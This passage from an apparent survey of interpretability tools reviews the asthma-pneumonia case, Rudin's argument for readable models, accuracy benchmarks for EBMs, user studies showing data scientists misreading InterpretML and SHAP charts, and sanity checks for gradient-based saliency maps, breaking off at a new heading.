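The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Their labels therefore recorded what happened after intensive treatment, but the project's purpose was to identify patients who would be in danger without it. A hospital that followed the predictions might have sent home patients with asthma who needed intensive care to survive. Test accuracy couldn't have exposed this problem, because the test patients with asthma had received the same care.

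The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. They chose logistic regression instead, where anyone could find the negative weight for asthma and change it.

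Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues' additive model learned the same asthma pattern from the records. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but say someone would need to investigate. The heart rate curve exposed a different problem in the records, which listed zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or had not been measured, and contained no values between 40 and 120.

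An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or raising it above zero. For the 86-year-old, setting it to zero raises the predicted risk from 0.24 to 0.30, and changing it to +0.30 raises the risk to 0.37. Few asthma patients went without the extra care, so the data are little use for choosing between these values, and the choice depends on medical judgement. The original test set is not a reliable guide either, because it contains the same misleading pattern, and a safer model may well score slightly worse on it.

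### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin objects that an explanation never matches its model perfectly. This would matter less if black boxes were much more accurate than interpretable models, but Rudin argues that they usually aren't for tables with meaningful features. If so, a court or hospital that chooses a black box risks a wrong explanation without gaining much accuracy.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. A finite dataset usually fits many different models almost equally well, and if those models are numerous and varied enough, they probably include one that people can read. The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues support the premise that many models fit equally well, since changing only a random seed produced equally accurate models that behaved differently. But the experiments don't show that a readable model could have replaced any of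 them, and Rudin presents the argument as a theory that may or may not hold.

Reading a model can also help developers improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

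A readable model also helps the people who use its predictions. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission and allow for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer has to prove that no such model exists. That would be very hard to prove, and the paper predicts that black boxes would rarely meet this requirement. Rudin's milder alternative would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems the most practical of the three,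 because it forces a company to try a readable model.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Much of Rudin's case depends on accuracy, which is easier to measure than readability. In Nori and colleagues' 2019 comparison on the Adult income data, the EBM and LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree library, both had an AUC of 0.928, compared with 0.907 for logistic regression.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *TabArena*. They selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and compared 16 types of model using Elo ratings, where a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win on ten out of every eleven datasets. The right-hand column shows the ratings after they tuned each type of model and combined several versions of it.

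| Model | Default settings | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1569 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1532 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1489 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1446 |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 919 |

With default settings, the EBM performs about as well as LightGBM and XGBoost, so a developer who would have used either without tuning loses almost nothing by using the EBM instead. With tuning, the EBM falls well behind, and RealMLP would beat it on about 83% of datasets. The best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower on average than the tuned EBM's. For example, if the EBM's AUC were 0.900, an error 14.4% lower would mean an AUC of 0.914. This comparison is demanding because nobody knows in advance which method will be best. Still, Rudin's claim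 that there is usually no significant difference looks too strong for developers who tune their models carefully. Networks pretrained on large numbers of tables were further ahead on small datasets, and newer versions have since extended their lead.

Other recent results are kinder to additive models:

- *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.9188 for EBMs on 40 datasets, against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. However, 16 of the datasets are synthetic, and the EBM's lead comes from those. The averages imply that on the other 24 all three score between about 0.908 and 0.909.
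- Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons on real tables. They conclude that the loss of accuracy is modest in many applications and that additive models hold up particularly well on smaller datasets.
- Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a different additive model with pairwise terms, built from smooth curves. It ranked in the top third of more than 30 models on 300 datasets. On 40 regression datasets where the test records came from a region missing from the training data, it lost less accuracy than LightGBM.

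*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on many features acting together.

### Where readable models run into trouble

Images are the clearest difficulty, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel is useless when the same pixel may be snow in one photograph and fur in the next. For text, word counts can serve as features, though they ignore word order. For images, Rudin points to neural networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were based on, though harder to train. A user can see which parts matched, but the network also learns how to measure similarity, and that measure remains hard to read.

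Rudin concedes that readable models can take considerable effort and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack analysts who can build them. She argues that the effort is justified when lives depend on the model, because a flawed one would do more harm. EBMs reduce some of the work. In the pneumonia project, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges by hand. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on those ranges, its AUC was about 0.01 lower than when it learned the curves itself.

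A model can also have too many curves to read. Caruana and colleagues trained another one on 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. That helps a doctor with one patient, but a harmful term that affects only a few people could easily go unnoticed. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, raises the related objection that the pairwise functions in EBMs are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair to a simple bell-shaped function. On six benchmarks, it roughly matched standard additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pairs.

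When features are correlated, a single curve can understate how much the model relies on the information they share. In the marriage example, each of the two curves shows only half the effect, so setting one to zero removes only half the pattern. The same could happen with asthma, because wheezing is also among the 46 features and may carry some of the same information. Deleting a feature and retraining doesn't solve this, since the model can then rely more on the correlated features. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves change when features are added or removed, and that they show correlations, not causes.

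Many people have to use a model that somebody else supplies. They could train an EBM to imitate its outputs, but the EBM would be a second model with the weakness Rudin objects to. Rudin sees no solution except regulation, because companies profit from secrecy. COMPAS's documentation suggests that the model would be readable if its owner published it.

### What people do with readable models

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) tested the two approaches on 400 French adults, who imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. One group of 100 saw a readable points system. Two other groups saw explanations of a neural network, one as Shapley values and the other as counterfactuals, and the last group saw no explanation. The points system and the network were about equally accurate. Each test had two questions, and the table gives the average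 number of correct answers.

| | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts helped or hurt the application | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How to change the application | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen to a different application | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values did best on the question they answer directly. They barely helped people work out what to change, although people who saw them felt better able to do so. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that Shapley values are poor at predicting the effect of a small change to the input. The study tested the points system on an easy case, a single loan application with six features, and the participants were consumers rather than developers.

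For *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) asked nine machine learning researchers and practitioners what they would want to ask a model. The team used the answers to define six capabilities: explaining one prediction, comparing several, asking what-if questions, finding similar records, locating regions where the model is unreliable, and ranking features by importance. They then built Gamut, an interface for additive models that shows the curves next to a chart of each record's contributions and a table of the data.

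In one example, two houses have almost the same predicted price, $190,606 and $188,620. The first has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295, while the second has a rating of 6, which subtracts $14,340. Other features offset most of this gap.

Twelve data scientists at Microsoft used Gamut in 90-minute sessions. All answered the prepared questions correctly and wanted to use the tool on their own data. Many were less interested in checking the model than in learning about the data or having something to show colleagues. Beginners tended to prefer explanations of single predictions, while the most experienced moved easily between these and the curves. Participants also asked for ways to compare groups of records, and the more expert ones wanted to leave a feature out and see how performance changes. One with a doctorate in statistics worried about correlated features. Most participants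 asked what-if questions so often that Hohman and colleagues suggest building tools that find counterfactuals automatically.

The participants were also quick to justify an explanation before asking whether it was correct. This is a particular concern for readable models, because someone who accepted a plausible story about asthma would have left the dangerous term in the model. The study didn't measure how often people miss such flaws, but a later experiment comparing InterpretML with SHAP examines this more directly.

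### What InterpretML demands, and its current state

An EBM requires labelled training data and the freedom to choose the model, so auditing a finished classifier requires InterpretML's post hoc methods instead. Training an EBM and displaying its curves takes little code. The official guide, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, does both in a short Python script using the Adult data, and the resulting model has an AUC of 0.931.

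Computing time is rarely a problem for ordinary tables. In Erickson and colleagues' tests, an EBM with default settings typically took 4.7 seconds to train per 1,000 records, compared with about two seconds for LightGBM and XGBoost. It made predictions faster than both because it only has to look up values and add them. Large problems can still be slow. The hospital readmission model, for example, took two to three days on ten computers.

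Users need enough statistics to understand log-odds, read heat maps and remember that correlated features share credit. Subject knowledge is probably the greatest requirement. Anyone can see that the asthma term is negative, but finding this alarming takes some medical knowledge, and explaining it takes knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

InterpretML remains free and open source. Its developers supplied the tuning settings for the EBM in Erickson and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, which suggests the project was still active then. R users can install an interface listed on CRAN as *Explainable Boosting Machines*, but it is at version 0.1.0 and relies on the Python package.

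## An experiment on how data scientists use InterpretML and SHAP

InterpretML's curves and SHAP's attributions help only if the developer looking at them notices what is wrong. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists notice. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and built those problems into a task based on the Adult income data. They then watched 11 people attempt the task and surveyed 197 more.

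### Six problems to notice

The interviews took place at a large technology company and lasted about 40 minutes each. Interviewees raised six problems. Five concerned the data, and the sixth was that it is hard to improve a model by studying a handful of its errors.

For the hands-on study, 11 people from a large technology company each received a notebook, a document that runs code and displays the results. It contained the altered income data, a trained model and one of the two tools, already set up. Six used InterpretML's additive model, five used SHAP, and all had a printed tutorial. After exploring freely, they answered ten questions, six of which pointed towards the problems.

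| Problem | What the participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | A false age of 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate types of employer | 1 of 11 |
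| Redundant features | Two columns for the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours in bands of 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Debugging from few cases | A request to improve the model using explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The false ages create a shortcut. Suppose there are 10,000 records, 2,400 of them for high earners, and 240 of those high earners get a false age of 38. If 250 people really were 38 and 80 of them were high earners, the share of high earners at that age rises from 32% to about 65%. A model trained on these records learns that being 38 is a strong sign of a high income, and its curve for age has a spike there. Education's importance is split across the redundant columns, as in the marriage example.

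On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. This figure is generous, because the questions named the affected features and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further. More than half of the successes also came from two questions that participants could answer with little help from the charts. One was about the age of the data, and the other only required recognizing that 20 errors are too few to work from. On the other four problems, participants succeeded 11 times out of a possible 44.

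The data scientists were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0.

### How participants explained the problems away

Some participants saw the spike at 38 and accepted it. One InterpretML user wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the ages. The result agreed with SHAP, and the user gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the test used the same altered records as the model, so it couldn't show that the pattern was real.

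Some participants also trusted the tools because of their reputation. The same SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another said they did not fully understand SHAP values but trusted them because the package was popular. Kaur and colleagues call this misuse through over-trust, since participants took the charts at face value when they should have used them to investigate.

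Two people had the opposite reaction and largely stopped relying on their tool. One, a SHAP user, couldn't work out how the software calculated its values and wanted to go back and check every earlier answer. This person also noticed that the charts had different axis ranges. Many others missed this and so misjudged how much each feature contributed.

### A survey with the wrong feature names

The survey tested whether people would object to an explanation that was plainly wrong. The researchers recruited respondents through the company's mailing lists and social media, and kept 197 of 253 responses after removing gibberish and copied answers. Respondents used the same data and models but saw ready-made charts and the results of common exploration commands instead of working in a notebook.

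Each person saw either a normal or a manipulated version of one tool's charts. The normal version showed the tool's real output. In the manipulated version, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts of overall importance and of single predictions, so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared to have the largest and vice versa. Normal InterpretML charts were shown to 49 people and manipulated ones to 51, while normal SHAP charts were shown to 51 people and manipulated ones to 46.

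The researchers had registered eight outcomes in advance:

| Outcome | Effect of rearranging the names | InterpretML compared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what the charts show | None found | More correct answers |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | None found | Higher |
| Mental effort | None found | Lower |
| Confidence that the explanations are reasonable | None found | No difference found |
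| Confidence that the model is reasonable | Lower | Lower when the names were wrong |
| Readiness to deploy the model | None found | No difference found |
| Stated suspicions about the data or model | None found | No difference found |
| Stated suspicions about the tool | None found | No difference found |

The first row isn't surprising, because someone can correctly read off the third most important feature from a chart with the wrong names. The important contrast, lower in the table, is between confidence in the model and readiness to deploy it. People who saw the nonsensical charts had less confidence in the model, so they didn't approve of just anything with a chart attached. Yet they were about as ready to deploy it, and few wrote down any suspicion. Across all four groups, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral, which leaves about two-thirds in favour.

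A further analysis suggests why the doubts had so little effect. Each additional point of confidence in the model was associated with an increase of only 0.23 points in the deployment rating. Many participants relied instead on their experience with similar models. One said that the performance figures seemed good and that the next step was to deploy the model and see if it worked.

InterpretML did better than SHAP where the two tools differed. Its users read the charts more accurately with less effort, and became more sceptical than SHAP users when the names were wrong. This supports the case for readable models, but the advantage didn't extend to what people said they would do with the model.

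### Stories and unread axes

Respondents often made up reasons for what they saw, which they could have done for almost any list of census features. One person with normal SHAP charts approved of the model for "correctly" treating widowed people as more likely to have high incomes, because they might have inherited assets. Another, whose SHAP charts had the wrong feature names, thought college education, full-time work, marriage and being white made "actual sense" as signs of a high income.

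The story about widows is also a claim about real widows, but an attribution only describes what raises the model's prediction, which may be wrong about them. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a review of 150 business research papers that use SHAP or LIME, defines misuse of these methods as drawing conclusions about the real world from their explanations of a model.

Many respondents also didn't know what the numbers on the charts meant. The researchers asked them to describe the axis that showed the score, and sorted the answers:

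| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | Curve for one feature | Overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong or no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

People in the last row often took the scores for the true labels or the model's predictions. The mistake matters because contributions on these charts are in log-odds, so a contribution of +0.5 raises a probability of 0.50 only to 0.62, and one of 0.05 only to 0.08. The table probably understates how well respondents understood the scores. Some of those who copied out the axis title may have understood it but not explained it, and Kaur and colleagues concede that they had trouble distinguishing a general grasp of a chart from a deeper understanding of its scores.

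More experienced people read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. But experience was only weakly linked to doubt. Its correlation with confidence in the explanations was −0.17. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw the manipulated charts and found no "red flags".

### How far the results go

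InterpretML users examined an additive model and SHAP users examined LightGBM, because running SHAP on the additive model would have taken too much computing time. The models had similar test accuracy (0.907 and 0.904), but they could have learned different patterns, and the charts had different designs. The result therefore favours one combination of model and charts over another, and doesn't show that attributions are inherently harder to read than curves. Two of the researchers, Nori and Jenkins, had introduced InterpretML the year before. Registering the outcomes in advance limits the room for bias, and most of the findings don't make either tool look good.

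The researchers made five comparisons for each of the eight outcomes and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. If no real differences existed, about two of the 40 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The drop in confidence caused by the wrong names is far too strong to be a chance result, but the smaller differences are less certain.

The hands-on participants all came from one company, and most didn't know the dataset. They had only one session with the tool, so people who use SHAP every week on their own data might do better. But the participants were also given questions that pointed to the faulty columns, which data scientists don't get at work.

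The study's largest gap is that it had no comparison group working without a tool. It shows that people with explanations miss serious problems, but they might have missed even more without the explanations.

### A comparison with no tool

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added the control group that was missing. They gave 119 practitioners the income data, with the false ages and redundant education columns, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and model. Four groups each had one explanation tool: InterpretML, SHAP, the What-If Tool, or Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, which is also interactive. The control group had an ordinary notebook with a boosted-tree model. They could still get explanations, with some hints, but had to find or write part of the code.

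| Group | Minutes on the five questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| InterpretML | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

The tools appear to have made people worse at the task. The researchers attribute this to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. Static charts gave people a plausible answer quickly, so they stopped looking. The interactive tools were tiring to use, and people fell back on assumptions to get through the questions. The control group had to read documentation and write code, which kept them examining the model for longer.

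The scores are even lower than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct and random clicking would score 40%. What-If Tool users picked the option that the researchers had written as plainly accurate 21 times out of 115, when chance would give 23. They may have misunderstood the tool, but some may have rushed. The study recruited partly through social media and paid everyone a $25 gift card. If people who only wanted the card were more likely to drop out of the harder control task, the gap between the control and tool groups would exaggerate the harm that the tools did. The experiment is good evidence that ready-made explanations don't guarantee understanding, but weaker evidence that they reduce it.

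Its results on confidence seem to contradict the earlier survey. In 2020, people who felt sure they understood the charts read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), but in 2024, people who were more confident in their answers did slightly worse (−0.25). This is probably because the 2020 questions asked what a chart displayed, while the later ones also asked what followed from it, such as why the model had got a case wrong. People may be able to judge whether they can read a chart but not whether they have drawn the right conclusion from it.

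### Experts and novices with SHAP

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) followed up on the question of experience in *From Curiosity to Caution* by watching 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP. The task used passenger records from the *Titanic* and had no planted problems, so the study wasn't a replication. Novices scored 80.9% on ten questions about the model and experts scored 74.2%, a difference too small to mean much with 23 people.

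Novices and experts made different mistakes. Novices studied every chart closely and treated SHAP's output as the truth about the data. Experts started from their own hypotheses, skimmed the charts and often preferred to write their own code. Several experts noticed outputs that suggested a problem in the data or model, but they blamed SHAP and trusted it less. Only two recognised that SHAP had revealed the problem. An expert who blamed SHAP for a spike at age 38 would discard the explanation and keep the faulty model.

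The study also had a recruitment problem that bears on the 2024 results. Its first call for participants, on public forums and LinkedIn, brought 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. Interviews showed that most of these people knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. Naqvi and colleagues discarded that round and recruited through universities, professional groups and trusted contacts. Online surveys of practitioners may therefore include many people who are not practitioners.

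### Reading more into a chart than it contains

Even an explanation that is correct and easy to read can mislead. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people in the UK to judge statements about models that predicted health risks. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of overall feature importance, a plot of how the prediction changes with two features, a counterfactual, and the model itself (either a logistic regression or a decision tree).

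The data scientists marked two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, an importance chart can show that glucose matters most to a model, but not whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk, because the bars don't show the direction of a feature's effect.

When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, people were right 85% of the time with the two-feature plot, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse when it didn't and the correct answer was "cannot infer". Counterfactuals gave the best result on these statements, but only 39% answered correctly, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The two explanations that people understood best were also among those they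 over-interpreted most. With importance charts and the models themselves, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

The researchers used simple models and explanations that matched them exactly, so faulty explanations can't account for the errors. The quiz format may account for some, since people expect most quiz questions to have an answer. The participants also weren't developers, but the data scientists in the 2020 survey had similarly inflated expectations, and some thought the tools could automatically check a dataset for social bias.

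### Whether a longer tutorial helps

If people misread charts because they haven't been taught the underlying ideas, better teaching should help. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) designed an explanation method based on how people explain things to each other, and wrote a roughly 40-minute tutorial for it.

The method uses the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence e favours a hypothesis h:

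woe(h : e) = log[P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, its weight is log 2, or 0.69. Adding this to the log-odds of flu before taking the fever into account gives the log-odds afterwards. If 10% of patients have flu, the log-odds start at −2.20 and rise to −1.50, a probability of 18%. The method keeps the starting point and the evidence separate because people tend to forget the starting point. With many classes, it rules them out in stages. For example, it first explains why a disease is viral and not bacterial, and then why it is flu and not another virus.

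Ten machine learning practitioners worked through the tutorial and then examined a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with the starting probabilities, and the section on them took a third of the tutorial time on average. Most ignored these probabilities or used them incorrectly. Participants could still answer later questions where the probabilities mattered, perhaps because the charts already included them. Seven of the ten correctly explained how the model had ruled out particular categories. Two gave wrong answers because they confused negative evidence with negative feature values.

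People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give better answers, but they may have been more careful throughout. The study had no comparison group with a shorter tutorial, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues put no hidden faults in the data. Their results suggest that practitioners can learn to read an unfamiliar explanation in under an hour, but someone who reads the age curve perfectly still has to question why 38-year-olds would have such high incomes.

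## Captum and related libraries: explaining neural networks from the inside

A network that classifies photographs works on pixel values rather than named columns like those the data scientists in those experiments used. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and testing them one at a time is slow because the model must run once for each. With access to the network's internals, a developer can calculate how sensitive the score is to each value in one forward and one backward pass. The developer can also examine the layers between input and output, and trace a prediction to particular training examples.

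Captum is a free library of methods for explaining neural networks built with PyTorch, a widely used Python framework. Facebook's AI group designed it, and Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Captum*.

### The gradient map

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed function to it, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would change the error. The same algorithm can find how a small change in each input value would change a class's score:

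M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, S_c is the network's score for class c, and M_c contains one number per input value. Plotting M_c as an image gives a heatmap that shows which pixels the score is most sensitive to.

In the invented income model, the gradient is 0.04 for age and 0.4 for education for every person. A network's gradient differs from one input to the next, and it can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the whole output. Similarly, a copyright tag could raise a network's score for "horse" so high that small changes to the tag no longer affect it, and the tag would be dark on the heatmap.

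Gradient maps also look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) examined one cause by altering a photograph imperceptibly and tracking the derivative for a single pixel. The derivative fluctuated strongly, even though the network classified every version correctly.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image:

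M̂_c(x) = (1/n) × Σ M_c(x + ε_i)

Each ε_i is random noise with standard deviation σ, and n is the number of noisy copies. If one pixel's derivative is 3, −1, 2, 0 and 1 on five copies, SmoothGrad averages these values and gives the pixel a score of 1. On a network that classifies photographs, the researchers got the clearest maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

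Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare against, so they judged clarity by eye, inspecting 200 images and looking for highlights on the object instead of the background. This is a poor standard for finding shortcuts, because the correct map for a classifier that relies on snow would highlight the background. They also acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might be important to the network.

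A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so the map can come out almost entirely black unless the software caps the largest values. The user has to decide whether the map should distinguish positive from negative values or show only their size.

### Integrated Gradients

To deal with flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input. Feature i gets

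IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the network's output, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the flat function above with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output.

A simple two-feature example is F = x₁ × x₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁. The points on the path from the baseline to the input are (2α, 3α).

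- For x₁, the attribution is 2 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 2 × 1.5 = 3.
- For x₂, it is 3 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3 × 1 = 3.

The attributions sum to 6, exactly the output at (2, 3) minus the output at the baseline, as completeness requires. A simpler method, gradient times input, uses only the gradient at (2, 3) and gives attributions of 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. These sum to 12, twice the output, because the gradients are larger at the end of the path than anywhere before it.

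The choice of baseline affects the attributions, just as background data do in SHAP. With a baseline of (1, 1), the attributions become 2 and 3, which sum to 6 − 1 = 5. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so with a black baseline, any black pixel in the photograph gets zero attribution, even if the network relies on it. If the copyright tag had black lettering, the attributions would not show the letters.

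Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. With the paper's formula, 20 steps give 3.15 for each feature in the example and 300 steps give 3.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are enough for most networks, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan derive Integrated Gradients from a list of requirements. One is that two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions, which rules out layer-wise relevance propagation, covered in a later section. Among methods that follow a single path, only the straight path, which Integrated Gradients uses, always gives equal credit to features that play identical roles and have the same values. Methods that average over several paths can also meet this condition, and the Shapley value is one of them. For F = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with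 a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sarpong and Commey note that proofs of uniqueness for Integrated Gradients consider only a kind of method chosen in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

The method has exposed some flaws in trained networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for, and found that the network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, several atoms got identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because a fault in the network's design kept information about atoms and their bonds from mixing fully. As with the flat curve in the What-If Tool, noticing the problem took knowledge of the subject, in this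 case enough chemistry to find the result odd. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also applies to Integrated Gradients, so an attribution doesn't reliably show what a small edit to the input would do.

### Heatmaps that barely change when the weights are random

A heatmap that falls on the animal looks convincing, but an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all, produces similar pictures. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They tried the methods above and several others, including these:

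- Grad-CAM uses a late layer of an image network, which consists of grids that each respond to some pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together and keeps the positive values. The result is a coarse map.
- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, which makes the picture sharper.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps together.

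In one test, they replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the heatmaps. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its heatmaps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps don't depend on the relationship between images and labels.

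Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, no matter how many layers the researchers gave random weights. After training on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the output.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Random weights scrambled which pixels had positive attributions and which had negative ones, so the correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But the outline of a bird was still visible, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Someone who looked only at the outline could mistake an untrained network's map for a real explanation.

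Adebayo and colleagues trace some of this to edges. In a network with a single layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filters are random.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) reply in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images may explain the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and an untrained one might both respond to it, and similar maps would then be correct. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the untrained one,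 and the plain gradient did equally well.

This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, which the 2018 results had put in doubt. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad. But they reran only the test with random weights, and mainly compared example pictures. With ordinary, centred photographs, a map that looks right may still give a developer no information about the trained network.

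*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* criticises the practice of randomising from the output layer down. Researchers still use the check, with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several and reports a method whose maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after random weights replaced the last three layers. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the pixels are in the same order of importance, and 0 that the orders are unrelated.) *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the check to a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 images from its apple classes:

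| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM: correlation with original map | SmoothGrad: correlation with original map |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad was better at highlighting the diseased spots on the leaves. But its maps changed little after the researchers destroyed the part of the network that identifies the disease, so highlighting the spots is weak evidence that the classifier uses them.

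### Testing a concept the user can name

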